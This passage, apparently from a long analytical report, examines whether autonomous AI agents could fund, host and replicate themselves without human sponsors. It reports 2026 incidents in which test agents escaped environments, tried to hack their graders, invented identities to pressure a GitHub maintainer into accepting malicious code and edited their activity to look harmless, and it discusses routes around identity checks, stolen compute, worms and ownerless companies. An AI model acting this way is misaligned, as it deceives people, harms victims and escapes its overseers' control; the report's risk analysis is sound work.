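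Buterin wrote that agents running without people currently produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and aren't even entertaining. Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, he argued, letting it run without people raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity. He thought people should be choosing the direction of AI instead of speeding it up, and that Ethereum existed to free people, not to set software loose while people's own situation stays the same or gets worse.

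Bankless also reported a reply from Nader Dabit, a well-known developer in the field, who argued that crypto has always advanced through strange experiments whose value only became clear later. This is a fair defence of experimenting, but it doesn't answer Buterin's second argument, because an experiment that turns out badly is useful only if someone can end it. As a compromise, the Bankless writer suggested running such agents in controlled settings, which would let the experiments continue but mean the agents were no longer sovereign.

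Wen's own safety argument was that people will build autonomous agents anyway, so it is better to do so in the open, where others can watch. *Personality Self-Replicators* concluded that Buterin's attempt to change Wen's mind had been "to no avail".

Buterin's objection also suggests that sponsors can be hard to dissuade. He is about as influential as anyone in that community, but he could not talk one enthusiast out of sponsoring such an agent or exclude automatons from Ethereum. On the same day, he was promoting a planned change that would get valid transactions processed even if the firms assembling them refused, which would protect an agent's payments as well as a dissident's.

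### What the agents earned

The most detailed outside account of an automaton's finances appears to be a user's report that reached a wider audience through a blog post by the pseudonymous developer vmxd, *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*. The post doesn't name the software, but the sales pitch it describes closely matches Automaton's. In 14 days the agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 running its model and earned nothing.

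The reason is clear from the agent's goals. One was "Create live proposal batch #265", and others involved drafting sales messages and listing possible customers. The agent kept preparing to sell things and never found a buyer, which fits Buterin's complaint about slop rather well. vmxd read the code and thought the engineering was good, but observed that a wallet only lets an agent spend, and that the threat of running out of money doesn't create customers.

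This is one user's report, and a better genesis prompt or a stronger model might have changed the result. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post published under the agent name Fortune Cat, reports that the agent had run on Conway's service for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 left. At the other run's spending rate of $2.80 a day, that would have lasted less than three days. There is still no independent confirmation that any automaton has covered its costs or made a working copy of itself unaided.

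If "thousands" meant 2,000 agents, then at $2.80 a day each, the bill on Wen's credit cards would have been $5,600 a day, or about $168,000 a month. These agents are cheap compared with Daniel's because they pay to use a shared model instead of each occupying a chip. Even so, no ordinary person could have paid for that many for long.

In a more encouraging story that circulated in 2026, a Japanese research project gave six agents $600 each and left them alone, according to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*. Five ran out of money. The sixth, nicknamed Sami, was still running after five months. It had looked for paid programming tasks, bid for work on marketplaces for agents and written books to sell.

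The story comes from a single thread on X, but the bigger problem is that the thread doesn't include Sami's earnings. At $2.80 a day, $600 lasts about seven months, so an agent could survive for five months without earning anything. To show that Sami supported itself, the researchers would need to publish its income and expenses, or wait until the original $600 could not have lasted.

### Launching an agent and going on paying for it

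The premise that a willing sponsor will exist is well supported if "sponsor" means someone who launches an agent and gives it money. Several people have already done this publicly, under their own names. If even a fraction of Wen's thousands were separate people, the earlier guess of one willing launcher per 10,000 holders of the weights may be too low. The examples of Ball's acquaintances and Moloch Research suggest that some people would also deliberately give up control.

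There is much less evidence that people keep paying, and some of it suggests that they stop. *The Graveyard*, a page on build or die, a platform where users fund agents with a deposit, lists 66 agents that have stopped. According to the site, they stopped when their deposits ran out, though it marks some as killed by their users. For each agent that ran out of money, someone could presumably have added a few dollars but didn't.

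The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it can't show what share of sponsors give up. Its users were also mostly hoping for a return, and an ideologue or a devoted friend might behave differently. But it suggests that a typical sponsor loses interest in an agent that earns nothing, and that forecasters should not assume someone who launches an agent will keep funding it.

The public record is also biased in the opposite direction, because everyone in these cases wanted attention, and in several of them attention was how the agent or its sponsor made money. A sponsor who had quietly kept a profitable agent running since 2025 would have no reason to tell anyone, particularly if the agent's income was illegal. The record would look much the same whether there were no such sponsors or fifty.

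No agent in these cases has publicly met all three conditions that the argument for irrelevance depends on: running on open weights, operating outside anyone's effective control, and making copies that lasted. Automaton and many OpenClaw agents relied on closed models that a provider could withdraw. Spore.fun's agents reproduced, but only by a route that people had built for them. Truth Terminal ran on an open model and was still going more than a year after its launch, longer than Sami, but it also had the most closely involved sponsor, who checked its posts and managed its money throughout.

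## What stops an agent that has no person behind it?

An agent with no sponsor, whether its sponsor lost interest or it never had one, has to find its own money and accounts or stop operating. It has to pass identity checks, pay its expenses, find a computer to run on and avoid notice. Identity checks are only one of these obstacles, but they also make paying and finding a computer harder.

### Where an unsponsored agent could come from

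In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball suggests that the first self-sovereign agents may escape while a company is training or testing them, or may be working agents that break out of the systems they run on. An agent that escapes from a test starts with a capable model and little else. It has no accounts, and its weights are on the company's computers. It must either copy out a terabyte or more of weights unnoticed, or leave them behind and run on an open model that is probably weaker.

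An agent that escapes its operator's control starts with far more resources. Suppose a company gives an agent a cloud account with a limit of $20,000 a month, and the agent uses it to start an unauthorized copy of itself. The company has already passed the identity check, and the cloud provider has no reason to object to a customer using what it pays for. The copy can run until someone at the company notices the extra server on the invoice.

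An agent can also become unsponsored because people forget about it. If Daniel stops thinking about his agent while his card still pays for its server, he is no longer knowingly helping it. But the agent still has a verified customer, a bank account and a phone number, so no check will affect it until the card expires or a payment fails.

An agent also needs a reason to keep going when nobody is directing it. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian summary of the CNAS report on sovereign agents, lists three: somebody might tell the agent to survive, its task might be so long or difficult that it never ends, or it might conclude that staying in existence is the best way to do its job. Ball makes a similar point about any capable agent with a long-term objective, since losing its money or computing power would hinder that objective. An instruction to keep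 a website online indefinitely could be enough. An agent whose task has an end will more likely finish it and stop.

### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, have all described agents that attacked real targets during tests. The testers paid for the computers, so none of these agents faced every obstacle at once.

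In the attack on Hugging Face, agents running mainly on an unreleased OpenAI research model got out of their test environment and ran code on dozens of the company's servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. They used exposed Hugging Face credentials and other security weaknesses. An agent that uses someone else's login does not have to prove its own identity. The agents also did not need to find money or a host, because their models kept running at OpenAI.

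Ball points out that the agents did not copy their weights or try to get replacement computing power, which an agent trying to survive a shutdown would rationally do. This is only mildly reassuring. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the agents tried to break into the system that graded their performance, which suggests that they were after a test score, and moving to another server would not have raised it. We therefore don't know whether they could have left if they had tried.

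Anthropic's incidents were less of a breakout. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so Claude reached it without exploiting an unknown flaw. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that the agents in the Anthropic case were doing exactly what people had told them to do. That is a fair objection to using the case as evidence of what agents want. It matters less for what they can do, because an agent that mistakes a real company for a pretend one still has to get past that company's login page.

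AISI's case has the most to do with identity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In the worst of them, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent created a GitHub account, according to a passage of AISI's technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer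 refused the code.

In 2023, the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested often failed even to open an email account. Three years later, an agent could invent people convincing enough for a site that doesn't ask for a passport, though not for a bank. The maintainer still rejected the code, regardless of the names attached to it. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

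One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. An agent that has to open its own account therefore needs to do so only once for all its copies, much as Daniel's copies share his card. A shared account has the same weakness as a shared card, because GitHub can remove the account and shut out every agent that depended on it.

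AISI had switched on the agent's internet access, so this was not an escape. AISI remains unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted way to solve the challenge. Outside a test, an agent might have less reason to go this far, and it would also lack a free computer to do it from.

### Identity checks in replication tests

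AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives results on 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, AISI's tests of the skills needed for replication. These tasks cover obtaining weights and computing power, replicating onto that computing power, and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

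RepliBench tests whether models can pass a know-your-customer check and buy computing power from a cloud provider. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at getting money and computing power, although Grey and Segerie put identity checks among the main remaining gaps. The models did worse at copying themselves onto the new machine and, it seems, worst at tasks where a sponsor's passport would not have helped.

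AISI used simplified versions of the real tasks and warns that success on them does not guarantee success outside the tests, so the results do not show that the models could have opened a bank account. A model may well be able to complete an identity form in a test, but the details on a real form have to match a person who exists.

AISI judged in the same report that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, because they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of the four stages, and one attempt at each, would get through all of them about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). An agent can often try again, which improves its chances, but a hosting company that has just rejected a false identity will probably look harder at the next application.

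### Covering the running costs

Ball considers the cost of computing the only constraint on replication that is intrinsic to AI, as opposed to one that people have to devise and enforce. Qu and colleagues split the cost side of their break-even condition into five parts:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

In order, these are the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

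Segerie's 2024 example used a chip that rents for $1 an hour. The $2 an hour used earlier for Daniel's agent is closer to the usual rental price of an H100, though prices change. The table assumes one chip running for a 720-hour month. It also includes guesses for other costs: $60 for tools, $40 for a small server and storage, $20 for fees, and 10% more chip time for failed attempts.

| Chip price per hour | Chip rental | Everything else | Total per month | Earnings needed per hour |
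|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $720 | $192 | $912 | $1.27 |
| $2 | $1,440 | $264 | $1,704 | $2.37 |
| $4 | $2,880 | $408 | $3,288 | $4.57 |

The agent doesn't need a whole chip to itself. The agent in vmxd's report spent only $2.80 a day because it bought answers from a shared model, so earning 12 cents an hour would have covered its costs. Qu and colleagues cite a model whose developer reports an operating cost of about a dollar an hour in some configurations. Renting a shared model is much cheaper than renting a whole chip, but the provider can cut the agent off. This is less of a threat with an open model, because several companies may sell access to the same weights.

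Qu and colleagues argue that it could be enough for an agent to make a profit only in a narrow field or only part of the time. Suppose an agent earns $10 an hour but finds only 60 hours of work a month. If it keeps a $2-an-hour chip running all month, it loses about $1,100. If it instead uses a simple script on the small server to watch for orders and rents the chip only when one comes in, its costs fall to about $250 and it makes about $350.

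Breaking even on average is not enough to survive, though, because income varies and nobody will rescue the agent after a bad month. If its average monthly surplus is μ, the standard deviation of that surplus is σ and its savings are B, a standard approximation gives the chance that it eventually runs out of money as:

exp(−2μB/σ²)

An agent with an average surplus of $100, a standard deviation of $500 and savings of $1,000 has about a 45 per cent chance of eventually going broke. Savings of $5,000 would reduce that to about 2 per cent. An agent with an average surplus of zero meets the break-even condition but will eventually go broke however much it has saved.

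The agent does not lower its risk of going broke by copying itself. If it divides $5,000 equally among five copies with independent incomes, the chance that all five go broke is again about 2 per cent. If they all do the same kind of work on the same platform, the chance is higher because their bad months will coincide. Daniel could keep his agent going through a bad month with one payment, so his agent can survive on much worse finances than an agent with no person behind it.

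### What agents earn

The agent in the earlier example, which wrote 2,000 blog posts, brought in about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. That would cover the cost of a whole chip at $1 an hour, but only about 60% of the cost at $2. With a shared model at $2.80 a day, it would have had about $180 left. But a man ran that agent and published the result under his own name, so the money presumably went to an account that he could open and the agent could not.

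Tests of freelance work are more systematic. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design, to a professional standard. Qu and colleagues quote a success rate of 2.5 per cent for Manus, one of the leading agents at the time. The calculations below start from this figure, but agents have improved a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to an agent released this autumn.

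An agent with monthly costs of $1,704 would need nine successful projects a month at $200 each. With a success rate of 2.5 per cent, it would have to attempt about 340 projects a month, or one every two hours. At 10 per cent it would need 85 attempts, and at 50 per cent only 17. Clients also leave reviews, so an agent that disappointed 39 clients out of 40 would soon have no clients and would need another identity to start again with a clean record.

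Ball also expects competition to leave agents earning little more than their running costs, and thinks many will turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent that starts out honest may discover that illegal work pays more as it adjusts its strategy to raise revenue, though they expect good alignment training to make this less likely. Crime also suits an agent without identity documents, since criminals can be paid without using a platform that requires a tax number.

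Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, accept that costs partly explain why no fully self-sovereign agent existed at the time. They think costs will only delay such an agent, because models are getting more efficient and computing is getting cheaper. But cheaper computing also helps the agent's competitors, so it may lower what clients will pay about as fast as it lowers the agent's bills.

### Can anyone block the purchase of computing power?

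People who work on AI risk disagreed in an online discussion about whether an unsponsored agent with enough money could buy computing power. One participant thought it would be hard to stop rogue agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. The same participant thought the agents would be easier to detect the more work they did.

Another replied that graphics chips are spread all over the world, mostly untracked, and that he could buy or rent them with hardly any identity checks. Even if America and its allies confiscated them, other countries might keep lax rules to attract AI talent. A third participant said he had rented three machines with eight H100 chips each the week before, without any check. At $2 an hour per chip, all 24 cost $48 an hour. They are enough for a full copy of a model with a terabyte of weights, which needs about 16.

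The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The sceptic was imagining a world that had already agreed to slow AI development drastically and was watching chips closely. His opponent accepted that governments could shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply, and that this would get easier as they handled newer chips more carefully. He claimed only that it would be very hard to shut agents down completely, and several of his suggestions relied on recruiting people to help.

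Their disagreement is easier to settle for an order of a given size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty hosting companies in the world might rent to the agent and that, for a small order, each independently has a 5 per cent chance of asking for nothing that identifies the customer. The chance that at least one asks for nothing is then about 92 per cent. For a large order, the chance at each company might be 0.5 per cent, and the overall chance about 22 per cent. An agent can look for the most careless company, so checks at most companies do little to stop a small purchase.

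How much computing power an agent has to buy depends mostly on the size of its model. For a far larger model, with 5 terabytes of weights, the participants estimated that an agent would need eight to twelve machines with eight chips each. Those 64 to 96 chips would cost between $92,000 and $138,000 a month at $2 an hour per chip. An agent that fits on one chip can shop around like any small customer, but one that needs 96 is a valuable customer, and a sales team will want to know who it is.

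The sceptic is probably right about the most capable agents but wrong about small ones, at least while open models that fit on a few chips keep improving. The American rules described earlier change little, because one is only a proposal and the other applies only to hundreds of chips or more.

### Routes that avoid the checks

Identity checks constrain an agent that buys things lawfully with ordinary money. An agent can avoid them by paying in some other way or stealing what it needs.

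| Route | Who asks for identity | What the agent pays | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying by bank or card | The bank, and usually the hosting company | Full price | Either company closes the account |
| Paying in cryptocurrency | The hosting company, if it chooses to | Full price | The company closes the server, but the agent keeps its wallet |
| Using a victim's cloud account | Nobody, since the victim has already passed | Nothing | The victim sees the bill |
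| Using a victim's machines | Nobody | Nothing | The owner repairs or unplugs them |

Anyone can open a cryptocurrency wallet without identification, and identity checks happen mainly at exchanges. Marino and Juels add that one user can have many addresses, and that nobody can freeze the balance or reverse a payment. Stablecoins are a partial exception, because their issuers can usually freeze coins at a particular address.

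An agent can avoid the exchanges if it earns cryptocurrency and can pay its suppliers with it. Qu and colleagues say that a growing number of services that sell computing or access to models accept cryptocurrency. Xu describes agents that spend part of their income on renting chips and hiring other agents, and thinks this financial autonomy would free them from human sponsors. But the agent still has to earn the money, and a hosting company that takes cryptocurrency may also ask for a passport.

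An agent that uses stolen access avoids both the identity check and the cost. The hosting company has already verified the victim, and the victim's card is charged, so the break-even condition is very easy to meet. The best-known replication experiments of 2026 used stolen access, so we can learn little from them about identity checks. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a computer and set up a working replica there in 81 per cent of its attempts. The open model Qwen 3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent.

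The experimenters had made replication fairly easy. Live in the Future points out that the targets ran flawed software that a competent administrator would have fixed, and that they already had chips able to run a model. The agents also had explicit instructions to replicate. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find such machines itself, and machines with powerful chips tend to belong to people who look after them.

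In October, Anthropic published a study that used much less powerful hardware. According to UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026), the researchers ran an open model with 26 billion parameters split across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The AI That Refuses to Die* gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that rate, an agent would need about 21 minutes to write one step of 500 tokens.

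A worm running on television boxes would therefore run its model very slowly, but it would not have to pay for hosting or pass an identity check. In the same study's simplified test, mentioned earlier, the open model that spread across eight machines was GLM-5.2, which was larger than the model it installed on the targets. A large model needs expensive chips, so somebody has to host and pay for the part of the worm that breaks into machines.

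The worm could do without that host only if a small model could manage the whole process. Anthropic found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. It expects small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if progress continues at the same rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warns that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. UA.News notes that a model still needs a way into each device, and a device with up-to-date security may not have one.

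Stricter identity checks would not stop a worm like this, and better security on household devices would not stop an agent that pays honestly from a wallet. It therefore makes sense that the CNAS report combines measures. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* reports that it calls for new laws to strengthen identity verification, cybersecurity and payments.

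### Getting noticed

An agent that gets around the identity check by stealing gives somebody a reason to look for it, because victims complain. If the owner of a stolen cloud account checks the bill every month, a copy running there lasts a month at most and must start at least one successor in that time for the lineage to continue. A copy that pays its own bill and bothers nobody could run for years.

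The summer's incidents give some idea of how long detection takes. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not detect unusual activity among its own agents until 19 July. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July. On 28 July a security alert picked up data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

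Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and have Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

All three organisations could do this because the agents ran on computers they controlled or monitored. If an agent rents its own server, nobody keeps its transcripts or can stop every copy within the hour. The hosting company sees the traffic and the bill, while the victims see the damage, so someone has to connect the damage to the server.

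People can also connect unrelated events. After several American technology failures in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that an industry contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

The forgotten agent may go unnoticed the longest. It attacks nobody, its payments clear, and the only person with a reason to question the bill has stopped reading it. It might run until the bank asks the customer to replace the card, which happens every few years, unless its task ends or its server breaks first.

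## Can an agent recruit, outlast or replace a sponsor?

When the payment card for a forgotten agent's server expires, the agent could look for another person to supply a new one. It could also have moved beforehand to resources that never need renewing, or hold its accounts through a company that continues without its founder. If any of these methods worked reliably, an agent could have a sponsor only at the start, and forecasters could no longer treat sponsored and unsponsored agents as separate populations.

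### Hiring people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks that software can't do, such as collecting a parcel. Alexander Liteplo, a cryptocurrency software engineer, launched it in early February 2026. An agent searches profiles by skill, place and price, posts a task, and pays the person who completes it. Qu and colleagues worry that self-sovereign agents will use such sites to hire people, in some cases for crimes. They mention the novel *Daemon*, in which a program outlives its creator and recruits human killers.

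RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers in its first days but only about 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. It now advertises over 787,000 profiles. These are the company's own figures, and profiles are free to create, so the counts are a poor guide to how often agents hire people.

Outsiders who checked found much less activity. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. About a third (99) had arrived through a software connection rather than the web page. A person can use such a connection too, but one account had posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which looks automated. Requesters had filled very few of the available places. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram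 page, did it and sent a screenshot, but received neither an acceptance nor payment.

YeckehZaare (2026) audited a larger set on 31 May in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Of 779 genuine tasks, 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Users or the platform supply the labels, and nobody verifies them. Two rival sites were nearly empty. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, WIRED's Reece Rogers offered himself for hire at $5 an hour for two days, and no bot approached him. The tasks he applied for himself were all advertising for AI start-ups. After he hesitated, one agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

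Artificial Studio (2026) makes a harsher claim, which deserves some caution because the source is a company blog. It reports that the German newspaper Die Zeit examined the site's exposed internal data and found no bookings on any profile.

YeckehZaare counted 241 listings that asked for proof of identity, but these required workers to show who they were, as they might for an employer, rather than lend their identity to the requester. Mehta and Deshkumar found a smaller number that asked people to open accounts, complete a financial site's identity check, or stand in for somebody else professionally. These are the closest thing in either study to a market in borrowed identities. Several attracted dozens of applications, so it would be unsafe to assume that nobody would apply. However, the applications don't show that the jobs were completed, and the researchers' clearest evidence of this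 kind of abuse pointed to human fraudsters rather than to agents acting for themselves.

A worker who doesn't know that the employer is an uncontrolled agent is not a sponsor. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 listings, and the site's own data described the requester as human in 300 of them, including every one that had arrived through a software connection. If the bank rings to ask about a strange payment, a worker who opened an account for $25 and forgot about it will probably say he didn't authorise the payment. The agent would have the account without the cooperation that made Daniel's so useful.

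### Persuading them

An agent with no money might try to persuade someone to help. The best evidence on how persuasive AI models are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), by researchers mostly from the University of Oxford and AISI. The paper reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

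| Human persuaders | Help they received | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | None | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours' practice and cash prizes | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Choice of issues, paid research, cash prizes | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, after coaching | Practice against the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice and cash prizes | 5.9 |

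The AI's lead in persuasion disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The fourth experiment is closer to recruitment because it involved money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

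Donating a few pence of a bonus to a famous charity takes a moment and carries no risk, unlike letting a stranger use one's passport. Nobody in these experiments lent a name, a card or an account, and the participants had already agreed to be paid for talking. The results do show that an agent could be a better recruiter than a human in the same chat window, which matters if the agent can hold enough conversations.

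Suppose, as a guess, that one person in 10,000 would agree to open an account for an agent after a single conversation. An agent that talked to 5,000 people would have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one such person, and one that talked to 20,000 would have about an 86 per cent chance. It could talk to hundreds at a time. But it has to reach them first, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many of the platforms where people can be contacted use verification systems. An unsponsored agent would therefore need accounts before it could recruit someone to open them.

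The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. Its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If willingness to sponsor an agent fades at all similarly, persuasion would suit an agent that needs one afternoon of help much better than one that needs a monthly payment.

### People who already act for a persona

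An agent would not need stealth to recruit some people, because they have come to see a chatbot as someone whose wishes count. *Personality Self-Replicators* contrasts agents that could spread by technical means with AI personas that depend on human hosts. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes such hosts. Many were GPT-4o users who posted manifestos that the chatbot had written, or prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chats.

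Two better-known people went beyond posting. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, said in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model had asked him for a lawyer, so he invited one to his house to talk to LaMDA. In 2025 the Guardian reported on Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman who had co-founded an AI rights group with a chatbot he called Maya.

Lemoine and Samadi gave their chatbots time, publicity and something like representation, but neither is known to have opened a bank account for one to spend from. The people who did supply agents with accounts and money, such as Truth Terminal's creator or the founder of Automaton, built the agents themselves and did not need persuading. There appears to be no public case of an agent finding a stranger and getting them to knowingly lend it a legal identity. A single case would matter a good deal, since the agent could then repeat whatever had worked.

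### What lapses when the sponsor leaves

With launch-and-detach, an agent doesn't need to recruit anyone as long as what its sponsor left behind lasts. Qu and colleagues regard launch-and-detach as a consequence of the agent earning, copying itself and adapting at the same time. But a sponsor can also walk away from an agent that does none of these well, and the agent will keep running until what the sponsor left runs out.

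Suppose Daniel stops paying attention. He doesn't close anything, but he won't answer letters, renew documents or send money either.

| What Daniel left | What happens without him |
|---|---|
| Bank card | Expires within a few years, and the bank posts the new one to him |
| Bank account | Stays open until the bank asks him to confirm his details and gets no reply |
| Phone number | Lasts as long as something pays the bill |
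| Cloud and freelance accounts | Stay verified until the company asks again |
| Tax duties | Continue in his name, and no agent can take them over |
| A company he formed | Loses its good standing after missed fees or filings |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Does not lapse |
| Open weights and the agent's own files | Do not lapse |

Only the items at the top refer back to a living person. If a sponsor leaves at a random point during a card's four-year validity, the card has two years left on average. From July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will require banks to update customer information at least every five years, and every year for higher-risk customers. Updating every customer's records yearly would reduce how long the agent lasts much more than asking harder questions when the account is opened.

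Tax problems take longer to appear but are more awkward for the agent. If it earns money under Daniel's freelance profile, the income is reportable as his. If he files nothing, the tax authority writes to him and can eventually take the money from his account. The agent has no power to sign his return, so it could lose everything even after three years of paying its server bills on time.

An agent is worse off if its sponsor dies than if its sponsor loses interest. A bank usually freezes a sole account once it learns that the customer has died, and an executor then checks each outgoing payment.

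The agent can use the time to move its spending from the upper rows of the table to the lower ones. While Daniel's exchange account works, the agent can convert his dollars and prepay for servers at a company that accepts cryptocurrency. Finding such a host and earning enough to pay it are still difficult, but the agent now has savings and a working server, which an escaped agent doesn't have.

### Three ways to divide the money

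How much hold a departing sponsor keeps depends on which of the three wallet arrangements described by Qu and colleagues he chose.

If the copies have independent wallets, the developer gets no income from them and has no financial means of stopping them. Automaton's design is close to this, because each child gets its own wallet.

If the copies share a wallet, Daniel can stop them all by withdrawing the balance the day before the monthly bills fall due, unless they have prepaid.

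The third arrangement, which Qu and colleagues call the dual-wallet or taxation model, lies between the other two. Each copy has a private wallet for its own costs. When the balance passes a set threshold, the copy sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. The developer can withdraw money from the shared wallet but not from the private one.

The tax slows the agent's growth, but Daniel can't stop it from copying itself by refusing the money. Suppose a copy has a surplus of $300 a month and needs $1,800 to start another. If it keeps the whole surplus, it can start one in six months. If it pays him 30 per cent, it keeps $210 a month and needs about eight and a half months.

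| Arrangement | Can he stop the copies? | Does he profit? | If he dies and nobody else has his key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | No | Nothing changes |
| Taxed | No | Yes | His share piles up unspent |
| Shared | Yes, if he acts first | Yes | The copies control the whole pot |

The shared wallet gives the sponsor limited control. Anyone with its key can move the money, and the copies need the key, or something equivalent, to pay their bills. If he started emptying the wallet, an agent that detected the falling balance could transfer the rest to a new one before he finished. To stop the agent reliably, he would have to make the wallet require his approval for large payments, but then the agent would stop working whenever he was away.

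The shared wallet gives the sponsor the most control while he is alive, but no person controls it after he dies. His executor may not know it exists, and the copies of the agent can keep spending from it. For an agent that must outlast its sponsor, the shared wallet therefore becomes an independent wallet with a larger opening balance.

### A company with nobody in it

If an agent could hold its accounts through a company with no human owner, it would in practice have its own legal identity. It would not depend on a human sponsor, who could die, forget a password or lose interest.

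Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law already lets software in effect run a company after its only owner leaves. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), called members, can settle most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. In Bayern's arrangement, a person forms an LLC and writes into the agreement that the company will follow a piece of software's decisions. The person, who is the only member, then withdraws. The company remains a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue.

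The obvious obstacle is that the uniform LLC act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the founder can exclude this rule in the operating agreement, because it is not on the act's list of rules that such an agreement may not change.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took the argument much further in his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*. He argued that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that governments, particularly in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register. A company can also move if its jurisdiction tightens the rules, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to tighten them. LoPucki expected companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime and terrorism, where having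 no human to arrest helps most.

Other lawyers doubted the first step. Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that Bayern was stretching the statutes, which are more naturally read as letting a company go without members temporarily, so that somebody can find a new member or wind the company up. The uniform act's wording is also a problem for Bayern, because it defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and a company without members has nobody to be party to one. A judge would probably ask what the legislature intended, and it is hard to believe that it intended to create ownerless companies by omission. No court appears to have ruled on a company deliberately left without members.

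Many company forms also require a human director or manager. A Delaware corporation's directors must all be human, a British company needs at least one human director, and a German GmbH, the usual form for a small firm, needs a human managing director. German lawyers call a GmbH that owns all its own shares a *Keinmann-GmbH*, and tend to accept it only as a temporary state.

This worry predates today's AI agents. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes how the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined, in the 1980s, a company that buys back its own shares and replaces its staff with machines until no people remain.

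Even if Bayern is right about the statutes, the empty company would still have to pass checks by a bank and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). American banks must record one individual with significant responsibility for running any company that opens an account, whoever owns it. The IRS issues a company's tax number only when the application names a human "responsible party". An LLC with no members when it applied would fail both checks.

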